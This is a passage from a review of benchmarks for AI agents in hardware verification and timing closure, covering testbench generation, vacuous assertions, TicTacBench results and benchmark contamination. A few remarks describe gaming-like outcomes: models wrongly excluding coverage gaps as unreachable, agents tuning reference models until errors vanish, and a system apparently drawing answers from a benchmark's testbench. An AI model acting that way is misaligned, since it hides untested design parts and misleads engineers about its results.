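Two pieces of human work improved the results: a summary of each specification and a library of UVM code for common buses. Using the summaries instead of the original documents raised coverage by nearly 30 points. For the AXI bus, whose separate channels have to stay coordinated, GPT-4.1 wrote correct components less than 7% of the time without the library and more than 90% of the time with it.

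To close a coverage gap, UVMarvel traces the signals involved back to the subsystem's inputs and gives the model only the relevant code. This added 11.5 points of coverage, while giving the model the whole design added 3.4. The models can also mark a gap as unreachable, and the final report may then exclude it. Excluding unreachable gaps is normal practice, but an engineer has to check each case, because a wrong exclusion raises the coverage score and hides an untested part of the design.

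#### A testbench that found a real bug

Kumar, who works at Arm, reports the only bug that any of these systems found in a design without planted bugs. The design is a bridge that passes transfers from a fast bus to a slower one. When transfers arrived without a pause while the slow side was still busy, the bridge sent a finished transfer a second time. The AI-written scoreboard caught the bug because it counted one transfer going in and two coming out. A testbench that an engineer wrote for comparison missed it.

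However, the AI had the advantage of a structured design description that listed back-to-back transfers to a busy device as a case to cover. An engineer with the same list might have found the bug too.

| System | Designs | Work by people | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| UVM² | 9, about 400 to 1,600 lines | Three templates, coverage scenarios | None reported |
| HAVEN | 19, 180 to 11,154 lines | Templates for all UVM components | None reported |
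| UVMarvel | 6 subsystems, 800 to over 3,000 lines | Summary of each specification, bus library | None reported |
| Kumar's framework | A bridge and three other bus designs | Structured description, corrections to 2.1–3.5% of lines | Left to future work |

### DVBench: complete testbenches against mutants

DVBench (Qian et al., November 2026) comes closest to testing the whole job. It gives an agent a specification and the names of the design's inputs and outputs, and the agent has to write a list of features, a test plan and a complete UVM testbench without templates. The 95 designs range from 142 to 22,722 lines. The agent can run its testbench on the correct design but can't see the design's code, so it can't copy the formulas.

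Nineteen experts worked on the benchmark for three months. Each design has ten mutants, and the experts kept only those that produce a visible difference with permitted inputs. One FIFO mutant drops a number that repeats the previous one, so a test has to write the same number twice in a row to expose it. An encryption mutant fails to reset a counter when the user keeps the old key.

To succeed, a testbench must pass all of these checks at once:

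| | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Accepts the correct design | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| Reference model is exactly right | 71% | 72% | 59% |
| Catches all ten mutants | 56% | 43% | 46% |
| At least 90% on four kinds of code coverage | 37% | 36% | 29% |
| All of the above | 21% | 17% | 15% |

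The first row shows how quickly models have improved. In mid-2025 they struggled to write valid testbench code, and HAVEN needed templates to get GPT-5.2's testbenches to compile. General coding agents now write testbenches that compile for nearly every task, without templates.

The 17% score in the last row is harder to interpret. It is far below the 99% of HWE-Bench bugs that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired, but coverage was the most difficult requirement, and the agents got no coverage reports while they worked. Engineers always have these reports, and UVM² and HAVEN depend on them. Without the coverage requirement, GPT-6 Astra in Codex would score between 21% and 51%. It also caught 86% of all mutants, so many of its failures were near misses.

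The results confirm that coverage is a poor substitute for mutants, although high coverage makes a good testbench more likely. GPT-6 Astra reached the coverage target on 35 designs but missed at least one mutant on 10 of them. On the 60 designs where it fell short of the target, it caught all ten mutants 28 times.

A testbench can also accept the correct design and still be faulty. GPT-6 Astra wrote 90 testbenches that accepted the correct design, but in 26 of them the reference model made wrong predictions on other inputs. The agent wrote both the tests and the model, so its tests tended to miss the cases it had misunderstood.

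#### What the agents failed to test

Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures by GPT-6 Astra from an earlier run. In 35 of them, the main problem was that the tests didn't include the right inputs:

- Boundary values were missing in 13 cases, including the packet type 0801.
- In 11 cases, the tests didn't combine operations in the way that would show the bug. For example, one testbench kept an address unchanged after the circuit had accepted it. A circuit that read the address too late would still have got the right one.
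- Timing or reset was the problem in another 11. One testbench for a FIFO never changed the input data during the first half of the clock cycle, after the FIFO should have stored it. This hid a mutant that kept copying the input for as long as the clock was high.

Another 13 failures came from the reference model, and 7 of these involved start-up values or signals that are unknown or undriven. The last two testbenches ran too long, and one of them had a test phase of more than 94 million clock cycles.

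Boundary values and combinations of operations are standard problems in software testing too. The timing cases and undriven signals, which make up 18 of the 50, have no close equivalent in ordinary Python code. The sample isn't random, but it suggests that most of the agents' mistakes were general testing mistakes.

The agents were also better at identifying what to test than at planning how to test it. GPT-6 Astra's feature lists scored 94% against the experts' lists, while its test plans scored 77%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the scores were 79% and 43%. To test a full queue in the FIFO, for example, a plan has to describe how to fill the queue, what to do once it is full and in which cycle to check the output. Making models plan first seems to help. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026) reports an improvement of 10 to 12% when a model writes a test plan before the testbench.

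There is no score for engineers working under the same conditions, but ordinary testbenches are far from perfect. In VeriBugBench, Meng and colleagues found that open-source projects' own testbenches exposed an average of 36% of the mutants. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 86% because it includes mutants that no test could expose. Still, we can't assume that the average human-written testbench would pass DVBench.

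### Assertions that can't fail

Assertions can check internal signals that a scoreboard doesn't monitor. Zheng and colleagues list three requirements for a useful assertion: it must be valid code, match the specification, and refer to the right signals in the right cycle. A tool can check only the first by itself.

An assertion can also hold for a useless reason. Suppose a counter should go from 0 to 9 and then return to 0. A model that is off by one might write:

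```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (q == 10 && en) |=> (q == 0));
```

This means "if `q` is 10 and counting is enabled, then `q` must be 0 at the next clock edge". The counter never reaches 10, so the rule never applies and a formal tool reports it as proven. The proof is worthless because the assertion would also hold for a faulty counter that returns to 1 instead of 0. Engineers call such an assertion vacuous, and they detect it by having the tool check whether the condition before the arrow can ever occur.

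A benchmark that counts every proven assertion as correct gives credit to vacuous ones, which hold only because their triggering condition never occurs. A better rule is to require that the condition can occur, that the assertion holds on the correct design, and that it fails on a mutant.

### Bugs that pass a mature testbench

Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to human-written testbenches in their November study, *Verify the Verifier*. They inserted 564 one-line bugs into four blocks from the OpenTitan security chip and ran the project's own UVM testbenches on the results. Of the changed designs, 241 passed every test.

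From those 241, the researchers removed duplicates, mutants that behave like the original, changes the tests never exercised, and cases their tools couldn't handle. That left 68 designs that behaved differently during the tests without causing a failure.

These bugs got through because of what the scoreboards compare. One OpenTitan block produces pulses of adjustable length. Its scoreboard skips the comparison when the time between pulses differs from the expected value, so a bug that changes this time disables the check that should catch it. More stimulus or higher code coverage wouldn't help.

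Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for what the scoreboards had missed. It read the documentation and a compressed record of all the signals during the passing tests, but not the RTL, and reported any behaviour that contradicted the documentation. It noticed the effect of the inserted bug in 55 of the 68 designs. It then wrote assertions based on these reports, and a formal tool checked them, confirming 41 of the bugs. When the model wrote assertions from the documentation and signal names alone, without the waveforms, it caught only 11.

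The system also produced many wrong assertions. Of 167 that reached the formal tool, 71 revealed a bug and 86 also failed on the correct design. The researchers could discard the 86 automatically because they had the correct design. A company wouldn't have one, so an engineer would need to review every failure. Some of that review would still be useful. Claude reported nine problems on the four original designs, and all nine were real contradictions between OpenTitan's documentation and its code.

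The study probably overstates how many bugs would escape in practice, because each test ran with a single random seed and OpenTitan normally uses more. But Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues did not change the scoreboards, so the gaps in what the scoreboards compare are real.

### What a decisive test would measure

The evidence suggests that evaluations of AI-generated testbenches don't yet measure engineering ability. UVM², HAVEN and UVMarvel all report coverage of about 90%, but DVBench shows that a testbench can reach that level and still miss bugs.

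Some evidence also supports the optimistic view. Agents have gone from writing invalid code to writing complete UVM testbenches in about a year and a half, and a library of bus code fixed most of GPT-4.1's trouble with AXI. The case for hardware being different is weaker here than it first appears, because nobody has given the same agents an equally strict test in software. The evidence for it is that agents failed on 74% of the testbench bugs in Phoenix-bench, and that some of their mistakes in DVBench are specific to hardware.

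DVBench also doesn't test whether an agent can tell a bug in the design from a bug in the testbench, which is one of the hardest parts of the job. Its agents run their testbenches on a design that is known to be correct, so whenever the two disagree, the testbench must be wrong. In a real project, the design may be wrong, and an agent that adjusts its reference model until the errors disappear will hide the bug it was supposed to find.

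A better test would give agents some correct designs and some with real bugs from old projects, without saying which is which. The agents would get the specification, a simulator and normal coverage reports, and would have to produce a testbench and a list of the bugs they believe they found. The score would count real bugs found, false alarms on the correct designs, and hidden mutants caught. Experienced engineers would do the same tasks with the same information, and the agents would also test Python programs of similar size with the same kinds of bug. If agents found most of the bugs in Python but few in Verilog, that would be the strongest evidence so far that hardware needs a different skill.

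## Timing closure: making a design run at its required clock speed

Timing closure means changing a circuit until every signal path is fast enough for its clock. The timing analyser reports which paths fail and by how much, so finding the problem takes less work than in debugging. It is harder to shorten a path without changing what the circuit does, and to predict whether the improvement will remain after place and route.

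### Setup slack

At a clock edge, a register takes in a new value, which appears at its output after a short clock-to-output delay. The value then travels through the logic to the next register. It has to arrive slightly before the next edge, because a register needs a steady input for a short period called the setup time. Whatever remains of the clock period is the setup slack:

slack = clock period − setup time − clock-to-output delay − logic delay

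Suppose the clock period is 2.0 ns (a speed of 500 MHz), the setup time is 0.05 ns, the clock-to-output delay is 0.10 ns, and the logic and its wires take 2.35 ns. Then

slack = 2.0 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 2.35 = −0.50 ns

At 500 MHz, the signal arrives half a nanosecond too late. The path takes 2.5 ns, so the circuit would work at 400 MHz.

Timing tools do the same calculation in a different order. *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026) defines setup slack as the required time minus the arrival time, which here is 1.95 − 2.45 = −0.50 ns. Two figures summarise slack across the whole design. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the slowest failing path, and total negative slack is the sum of the slack at every point where a signal arrives late. If signals also reach two other registers 0.20 and 0.10 ns late, WNS is −0.50 ns and total negative slack is −0.80 ns.

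One fix is pipelining, which places a register in the middle of the logic. If the two halves take 1.20 and 1.15 ns, their slacks are +0.65 and +0.70 ns, so the design passes. The circuit still accepts a new input on every cycle, but each result comes out one cycle later, and everything that uses the result has to allow for this added latency.

### Hold violations

A signal can also arrive too early. A register needs its input to stay steady for a short hold time after the clock edge. If the path from the previous register is very short, the new value can replace the old one before the receiving register has stored it.

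Suppose one register with a clock-to-output delay of 0.10 ns directly feeds another with a hold time of 0.03 ns. The clock reaches the second register 0.12 ns later than the first because the clock wires have different lengths. The hold slack is 0.10 − 0.03 − 0.12 = −0.05 ns.

The clock period doesn't appear in this sum, so a chip with a hold violation can fail at any clock speed, while one with a setup violation may still work at a lower speed. Engineers usually fix hold violations during physical design by adding small delays to the short paths.

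### Other ways to shorten a path

Retiming moves an existing register instead of adding one. Suppose the stage after the 2.35 ns of logic takes 0.45 ns. If the designer moves the register between them so that 0.95 ns of logic shifts from the first stage to the second, each stage takes 1.40 ns and has a slack of +0.45 ns. The result still comes out in the same cycle as before.

A designer can also replace the logic with a faster structure. The simplest adder works like addition on paper, with a carry moving from each position to the next, so in a 64-bit adder a carry may have to pass through all 64 positions. A Kogge-Stone adder uses many more gates and wires to compute the carries in parallel. It first determines whether each position creates a carry (both bits are 1) or passes one on (exactly one bit is 1). It then combines this information for groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 positions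 in six rounds.

Pipelining doesn't work everywhere. The group-sum circuit in the section on waveforms adds each new number to a running total, so it needs the previous total at every clock edge. An extra register inside this feedback loop would delay the total and change the results.

### How TicTacBench works

The most direct test of these skills is *TicTacBench*, which Wang, Fang and colleagues published in September 2026. They started with 90 designs from RTLLM and RTL-OPT, another benchmark described below. They kept 25 whose slow paths lie in arithmetic, pipelines or control logic, then added versions of five of these that allow extra latency, for a total of 30 tasks.

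In each task, the agent gets the required clock period, a correct design that is too slow to meet it, and timing reports from before and after place and route. It can read the files, edit the code, compile it, check that it still matches the original, and run timing analysis on the synthesised circuit a limited number of times, but it can't run place and route.

After the agent submits its design, an equivalence checker compares it with the original. In 25 tasks, the outputs must match in every cycle. In the other five, they must match after a delay of exactly the permitted number of cycles. Designs that pass then go through synthesis, place and route, and a final timing analysis with open-source tools. A task counts as closed only if no path has negative setup slack in that analysis.

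#### Why early timing estimates mislead

Before place and route, the tool can only estimate wire delays. Suppose it estimates a total delay of 1.80 ns for a path in the example above, which gives a slack of +0.05 ns. If two of the gates are then placed far apart and the longer wire adds 0.20 ns, the slack becomes −0.15 ns and the design fails timing.

Wang and colleagues found that many designs that seemed to meet timing before place and route failed to meet it afterwards. The best-ranked agent also differed between the timing results from before and after place and route. Wiring can account for most of a path's delay. *LATCH* (Gu, Youngman and colleagues, 2026) describes an FPGA-based processor whose slowest path took 20.5 ns, including 18.5 ns of wiring delay.

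Engineers normally run place and route, look at the new report and try again. Wang and colleagues ruled this out because these runs are expensive and companies ration them. TicTacBench therefore measures whether an agent can close timing without seeing the result of its changes, which is harder than the job engineers do. Wang and colleagues' reason holds for large designs, but most of the TicTacBench designs are small. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed the same family of open-source tools on a 96-core machine. A design with 751 cells took 2.9 minutes and a processor with 27,590 cells took 18.3 minutes. The test it proposes allows 3 to 20 full runs per task.

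### What the agents closed

Wang and colleagues tested eight models, all from the first half of 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 did best and closed 16 of the 30 tasks (53.3%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed around 40%, and the others closed fewer. There were 7 tasks that no model closed.

A narrow miss counts as a failure. On one of the seven unsolved tasks, a circuit that joins pairs of 8-bit values into 16-bit ones, Kimi K2.6 got within about 0.01 ns of the target, with roughly twice as many cells as the other agents' versions. The agents also failed on a circuit that adds products to a running total, even in the version that allowed extra latency, perhaps because pipelining can't shorten the loop that holds the total.

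The scores are imprecise because there were only 30 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the closure rate is roughly 36% to 70% for GPT-5.4 and about 25% to 58% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each agent tried each task only once, so a second run might have changed the ranking.

#### Better slack but fewer closed designs

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the original timing violation each agent removed. For example, improving the worst negative slack from −0.50 to −0.10 ns removes 0.40 of the 0.50 ns violation, or 80%. A design that meets timing counts as 100%, even if it has slack to spare.

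DeepSeek V4 Pro did best by this measure, with an average of 55.9%, although it closed only 12 tasks. For example, an agent that improves slack from −0.50 to −0.10 ns on each of two designs averages an 80% improvement but closes neither, while an agent that closes one and leaves the other unchanged averages only 50%.

Since closed tasks always count as 100%, the published averages also reveal how the agents did on the tasks they failed to close:

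| Model | Tasks closed, of 30 | Average slack improvement, all tasks | Average on tasks not closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 48.7% | about −10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 55.9% | about +26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 44.6% | about +17% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | −1.7% | about −33% |

GPT-5.4's failed attempts left the timing slightly worse on average. Wang and colleagues suggest that it made larger rewrites, which can remove the original slow path but sometimes create a new one. DeepSeek V4 Pro seems to have made smaller repairs that usually helped but often weren't enough. An engineer could discard a rewrite that made the timing worse, so GPT-5.4's approach is probably more useful in practice. But the agents had to choose a final version before seeing its timing after place and route.

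#### An 8-bit multiplier

Only GPT-5.4 closed a task involving a pipelined 8-bit multiplier. The original circuit adds four partial results and stores the total in an output register. Simplified, the slow part is:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  total <= s0 + s1 + s2 + s3;
```

All the additions have to finish within one clock period. Failed attempts kept this structure, and the worst of them missed the target by 1.73 ns, with 35 setup violations. GPT-5.4 moved the registers into the middle of the addition:

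```
always @(posedge clk) begin
  p0 <= s0 + s1;
  p1 <= s2 + s3;
end
assign total = p0 + p1;
```

Each path into a register now contains only one addition. The last addition happens after the registers, where the old circuit sent the stored total straight to the output. Because this is retiming, the result is still available in the same cycle. The change is short, but it requires noticing the unused time after the old circuit's register.

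### Six kinds of failure

To find out why agents failed, Wang and colleagues compared each failed run with the most successful run on the same task. They sorted the differences into six categories:

| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Poor use of timing reports | The agent reads the report but edits code that isn't on the slow path |
| Slow arithmetic | It keeps a long chain of calculations, such as a slow adder |
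| Poor pipelining | It adds or moves a register without splitting the slow path |
| Control logic in the way | It leaves a decision or comparison in the middle of a data path when the circuit could make it earlier |
| Poor search | It keeps trying variations of the same small change |
| Accepting too early | It submits a design that barely passes before place and route |

An accumulator task illustrates the first problem. The timing report identifies the slow path only by labels the synthesis tool generated, `_148_` and `_155_`. GPT-5.4 worked out that these belonged to the adder's carry logic and rewrote that logic. Other agents made plausible changes elsewhere in the circuit that left the slow path unchanged.

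A 64-bit pipelined adder illustrates the fifth. The agents that failed tried several similar adders and settled on Verilog's built-in `+` because it looked best before place and route. The successful run used a Kogge-Stone adder and computed part of the carry information one stage earlier.

For the weaker agents (MiniMax M2.7, Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.1), 77% to 81% of failures came from process problems, namely poor use of reports, poor search or accepting a result too early. For the four stronger agents, 71% to 82% came from the circuit design. This suggests that a better process could help weaker models quite a lot, while stronger ones need more knowledge of circuit structures.

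The categories deserve some caution because an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned them and was also one of the models tested. The method also can't explain much about the seven tasks that no agent closed, since they had no successful run to compare with.

### A written procedure for the agents

Wang and colleagues turned the six categories into written instructions. Before editing, the agent has to identify the slow path and the lines of code that produce it. It must state what a change will improve, such as the number of logic levels, and show that any new register splits the slow stage. It has to abandon changes that leave the same path slowest, and it shouldn't accept a design that has no spare time before place and route.

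| Model | Closed without instructions | Closed with instructions | Slack improvement without | Slack improvement with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 17 | 48.7% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 13 | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 7 | 11 | −1.7% | 17.0% |

With the instructions, the three models closed eight more designs in 90 attempts, an average gain of about 9 percentage points that could partly be luck. GPT-5.4 closed only one more. The improvement in slack is more convincing because it was around 18 points for every model. For GPT-5.4, the instructions seem to have mainly prevented harmful rewrites. On the tasks it didn't close, its average slack change went from about −10% to about +22%.

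However, the instructions came from failures on the same 30 tasks, so they will naturally help with those tasks. The procedure needs to be tested on new designs.

The result gives some support to the optimistic view, since a page of advice is much cheaper than training a new model. Newer models may also need less help. In a pilot for CLOSER-Bench in July, GPT-5.6 in Codex rewrote a small processor to run at 181.7 MHz. Zhou and colleagues had set 120 MHz as the speed for full marks, and their reference solution reached 99.0 MHz. This was only one design with an easy target, but it shows that an agent can make large timing improvements to a complete processor core.

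### What speed costs in area and energy

A faster circuit is often larger. TicTacBench measures this trade-off by multiplying a circuit's area by its effective clock period, which is the required period plus the amount by which the slowest path misses it. In the example at the start of this section, closing timing reduces the effective period from 2.5 to 2.0 ns. If the repair makes the circuit 25% larger, the product stays the same. If it adds more area than that, the product rises, which is a worse result.

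The TicTacBench abstract gives the best agent's closure rate, then a 7.18% worsening of this product and an 8.83% improvement in a similar measure, energy multiplied by the square of the effective period. The last two figures are averages over all eight agents, not GPT-5.4's results. GPT-5.4 worsened the area measure by only 2.5% and improved the energy measure by 5.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst area result, a worsening of 11.9%.

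A design that meets timing can still waste power and area. Seven agents closed timing on a 32-bit divider, but their versions used between 12 and 306 milliwatts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's version used the most power and had 68,900 cells, compared with 26,500 in the smallest. All seven get the same score under pass-or-fail grading, although few companies would accept a divider that uses 25 times as much power as another working version.

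### Changing the layout instead of the code

Engineers can often improve timing after place and route by moving gates, copying a heavily loaded driver or rerouting a wire. In October, Gu and colleagues tested how well seven models could do this on 16 FPGA designs. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each had one attempt per design at each of three levels of freedom:

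| What the model could do | Working designs, of 112 | Faster designs, of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from nine procedures written by engineers | 110 | 91 |
| Choose individual tool operations and their targets | 80 | 67 |
| Write its own procedure | 20 | 2 |

Working designs gained a median of 3.2% in speed with the engineers' procedures and 3.4% with individual operations, so more freedom added almost no speed. It also led to many more failures. The last row may reflect the format of the answers more than knowledge of timing, because only 25 of the 112 attempts produced a proposal that met the rules.

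In a second experiment, the models used the engineers' procedures repeatedly. When they could also try several alternatives and read notes on when each procedure works, they gained 20.3% on average. A simple formula that chose procedures without a language model gained 19.9%. On the eight designs that Gu and colleagues hadn't used to develop the formula and the notes, the models gained 11.9%. The formula gained 9.7%, but it didn't improve five of the eight. The models were more dependable on unfamiliar designs, but most of the gain seems to come from the engineers' procedures.

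*PACT* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 35 routed FPGA designs. Its agent chose from a fixed set of changes, kept only those that passed every check, and raised clock speed by an average of 22.3%. A Codex agent without this structure gained 9.8%, less than the 15.1% from DATuner, an older program that searches through tool settings.

These percentages measure gains in clock speed, not timing closure. The largest gain in Gu and colleagues' study took a processor from 48.2 to 97.5 MHz, but its slowest path still missed the target of over 600 MHz by 8.7 ns. That target was never realistic for the design. The experiments show that models can help speed up a finished layout, but not how often they would reach a realistic target speed.

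### Tests that stop at synthesis

Place and route takes time, so several benchmarks evaluate circuits right after synthesis. These benchmarks are useful for comparing area and, more roughly, delay. *ResBench* (Guo and Zhao, 2025) is a simple example, with 56 FPGA problems scored on correctness and the number of logic blocks used.

#### The Hardware Quality Index

In March 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, scored 32 models on 202 module-writing tasks, with five attempts at each. A circuit that doesn't compile, synthesise and pass its tests gets zero. For the rest, they compute a cost relative to an expert's circuit:

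cost = 0.5 × area ratio + 0.5 × delay ratio + 0.1 × extra warnings

The Hardware Quality Index is 100 divided by the cost, up to a maximum of 100. A circuit that is 20% larger and 30% slower than the expert's, with one extra warning, has a cost of 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.10 = 1.35 and scores 74.

A smaller area can offset a longer delay, so a high score doesn't mean that a circuit meets its timing. A circuit with half the expert's area and 1.5 times the delay has a cost of 1 and scores 100, even though it might be far too slow for its clock.

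Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 85.1, using the best of five attempts per task. Fu and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate how good the circuits are. Their main example is GPT-4.1, which solved 76.7% of the tasks but had an overall score of 62.8. However, only the overall score gives complex tasks more weight. With the same weighting, GPT-4.1's pass rate is 66.7%, about 4 points above its overall score. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from failing complex tasks, and the circuits that worked were usually close to the expert's in area and delay.

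That is good news for the models, with the limitation that the study didn't go beyond synthesis, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

#### RTL-OPT

*A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces RTL-OPT, which tests whether models can improve working code. Engineers wrote its 36 pairs of circuits, each with an inefficient version and an improved one. In one pair, the inefficient version computes 10 + 3 × `sel` at every clock edge, while the improved version looks up the answer in a table, which reduces area by 14% and power by 12%.

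Whether a change counts as an improvement can depend on the synthesis tool. Lu and colleagues re-examined 43 pairs from an older benchmark, each with an inefficient version and a supposedly better one. The supposedly better version was better in 24 pairs with Yosys, but in only 13 with Synopsys's commercial tool at its strongest setting. Some of the inefficient versions contained steps such as adding 0 or multiplying by 1, which a good synthesis tool removes automatically. For RTL-OPT's own pairs, the improved version was better in 33 cases with Yosys and 35 with the commercial tool.

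The four models tested were already old. DeepSeek R1 improved 15 of the 36 circuits and beat the engineers on 5, but only 22 of its versions still worked. GPT-4o-mini improved 7 circuits, and 27 of its versions still worked. Common mistakes included adding pipeline stages that violated the latency requirement and reusing a register while the circuit still needed its old value.

RTL-OPT mostly tests area and power, because 30 of the 36 inefficient circuits already meet the 1 ns clock period used for the main results. The engineers' versions of the other six also miss it. Their 16-bit divider uses less than half the area and power of the original, but its worst negative slack worsened from −3.43 to −3.83 ns. That trade is reasonable when power matters most, but not when the goal is to meet the clock.

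#### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Xu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*, made circuits more complicated without, in principle, changing their behaviour. A good optimiser should produce equally good results from both versions. For state machines, they added states that only lead to the next state. For clock logic, they split one clock domain into two synchronised ones.

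The table shows results on the complicated versions, relative to what Yosys produced from the originals:

| Method | State machines: delay | State machines: area | Clock domains: delay | Clock domains: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 7.93 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Yosys | 1.01 | 2.93 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

GPT-4 made the state machines faster by adding registers, but their area grew almost eightfold and their power use tripled. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models do no better than ordinary synthesis tools on complex timing logic, because the models don't understand it well enough. Their figures only partly support this, since Claude matched or beat Yosys on delay and area in both groups.

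The test also has a problem, because adding states can change the behaviour that the prompt told the models to preserve. Each added state normally takes a clock cycle, so in the study's traffic-light example, three extra states would keep the light green for three more cycles unless the designer shortened the timer to match. A careful model might therefore have been right to leave such states alone. The study is better evidence that GPT-4 ignored the overhead of extra registers than that language models in general can't reason about timing.

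### What remains untested

None of these studies tests whether an agent can repair a hold violation. Lin and colleagues reject any change that violates a hold requirement, but their agent's goal is a higher clock speed. TicTacBench excludes hold violations because changes to the RTL can do little to fix them.

TicTacBench also uses only one clock per design. When a signal passes between unrelated clocks, the time from one edge to the next varies, so the slack formula no longer applies and the designer needs synchronising circuits. The clock-domain cases in Xu and colleagues' study don't have this problem, since their two clocks run in step.

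Another gap is designs built around memories, which TicTacBench excludes. A designer can't put a register inside a ready-made memory block, and on an FPGA can't move the block either. Some of Gu and colleagues' designs contain many memories, and the one with 660 memory blocks gained at most 2% in speed.

Full chips combine all of these problems. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to full-chip size, with ten designs of up to 1.48 million cells that agents take from a netlist to a finished layout using commercial tools. Its system raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate from 18.9% to 84.4%. But the benchmark also includes short tasks, such as writing the right command for a timing tool, so 84.4% isn't the share of large designs that met timing. The agents also start from a finished netlist and can't go back to the RTL.

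On a real project, an engineer with a slow path has to decide whether to change the code, the constraints or the layout. Zhou and colleagues designed CLOSER-Bench to test how agents make this decision, using three tasks on the same design. One task ends with working RTL, another starts from slow RTL and ends with a layout, and the third covers the whole process. By July they had built the design, which includes a memory block, but hadn't yet run the comparison.

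## How far the benchmarks can be trusted

GPT-5.4 in Codex resolved 70.7% of the bugs in HWE-Bench, but Wang and colleagues report 34.3% for the same model and harness on the project-level debugging tasks in RTL-BenchLS. The two benchmarks differ in their rules as well as their projects and bugs. Agents had up to six hours per task in HWE-Bench, but only half an hour in RTL-BenchLS for all but the difficult tasks. HWE-Bench accepts any patch that passes its tests, whereas a bug fix in RTL-BenchLS has to behave exactly like the developers' fix, and some other changes have to match the developers' patch.

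A model's score can halve without any change in its skill, which supports the view that the tests don't yet measure engineering well. How much this matters depends on how common such problems are and whether they raise or lower scores.

### Solutions that models may have seen

If a benchmark's answers are public, a model may have learned them in training. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriContaminated*, looked for signs of this in 12 models on VerilogEval and RTLLM. One method collects 50 answers to each problem and flags the problem if many are nearly identical. The other looks at the least predictable words in an answer, because memorised text should contain few surprises. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both methods flagged at least 97% of the problems.

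A competent model will often repeat itself on a small circuit because there are only so many sensible ways to write one, so repetition alone doesn't show that it memorised the solution. GPT-4o also solved only 60% of the VerilogEval problems in this study, which is hard to explain if it had memorised nearly all the solutions. For other models, the two methods give very different results. On RTLLM, one flagged 24% of the problems for Llama 2 and the other flagged 84%, although Llama 2 solved none of them.

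Rewriting the problem descriptions gives a more useful test, since a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on new descriptions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote four new descriptions of each problem in *RTL-BenchMT*. The score of CodeV, a Verilog specialist, fell by 9.6%, while GPT-4o's fell slightly and Llama's rose. In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and one new description per problem. On VerilogEval, GPT-5.4 failed six problems it had previously solved and solved eight it had previously failed, so the new wording did not lower its overall score.

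This is reassuring about wording, but a model that has learned a problem's solution could still recognise the circuit from a new description. The same concern applies to the public fixes in HWE-Bench, for which Cui and colleagues report no contamination check. A simple check would be to compare a model's success on bugs fixed before and after its training cutoff.

Sometimes the overlap between training and test data is known. Eryilmaz trained a small Qwen model partly on Claude's successful answers to VerilogEval problems, then tested it on VerilogEval. The model solved only 36.5% of the problems in single attempts, so even direct exposure doesn't guarantee a high score. However, the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on new problems.

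### Descriptions that don't match the tests

In RTL-BenchMT, Wang and colleagues also searched for faulty tasks. They ran several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and collected the tasks that every model failed. An AI agent then compared the failed answers with each task's description and reference code. If an answer did what the description asked, the task was suspect, and engineers checked it by hand.

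| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by every model | Confirmed as faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval Human, version 2 | 156 | 18 | 8 |
| RTLLM | 50 | 8 | 5 |
| CVDP, complete a module | 94 | 11 | 4 |
| CVDP, write from a specification | 77 | 28 | 5 |

Some of the faults are trivial. One VerilogEval description leaves out the module name that the test requires, `TopModule`, so GPT-4o wrote correct logic but failed because it named the module `TopLevel`. A CVDP task includes sample code with a syntax error, which models copy into their answers. In other tasks, a hand-drawn diagram numbers the inputs differently from the test.

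Correcting the descriptions barely changed the overall scores. On VerilogEval, GPT-4o rose from 68.8% to 71.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.3% to 76.9%. But eight faulty problems matter much more for systems that fail only a handful. In NVIDIA's study, Claude Opus 4.6 never solved six or seven VerilogEval problems, which NVIDIA attributed to gaps in the model's knowledge. If those are mostly the faulty problems, the failures are due to errors in the benchmark instead.

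VeriTrace solved all 156 problems, presumably because it got the information missing from the faulty descriptions from the benchmark's own testbench. A perfect score on a benchmark with faulty descriptions is a reason to check what information the system had.

The counts in the table are probably too low. The search began with tasks that every model failed, so it would have missed any faulty task that even one model passed by a lucky guess.

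### Correct designs that fail

Some descriptions allow several correct circuits, while the test accepts only one. Suppose a description says that `rst` sets `q` to zero. A model could write either of these:

```
// q clears at the next clock edge
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) q <= 0;
  else     q <= d;

// q clears as soon as rst goes high
always @(posedge clk or posedge rst)
  if (rst) q <= 0;
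  else     q <= d;
```

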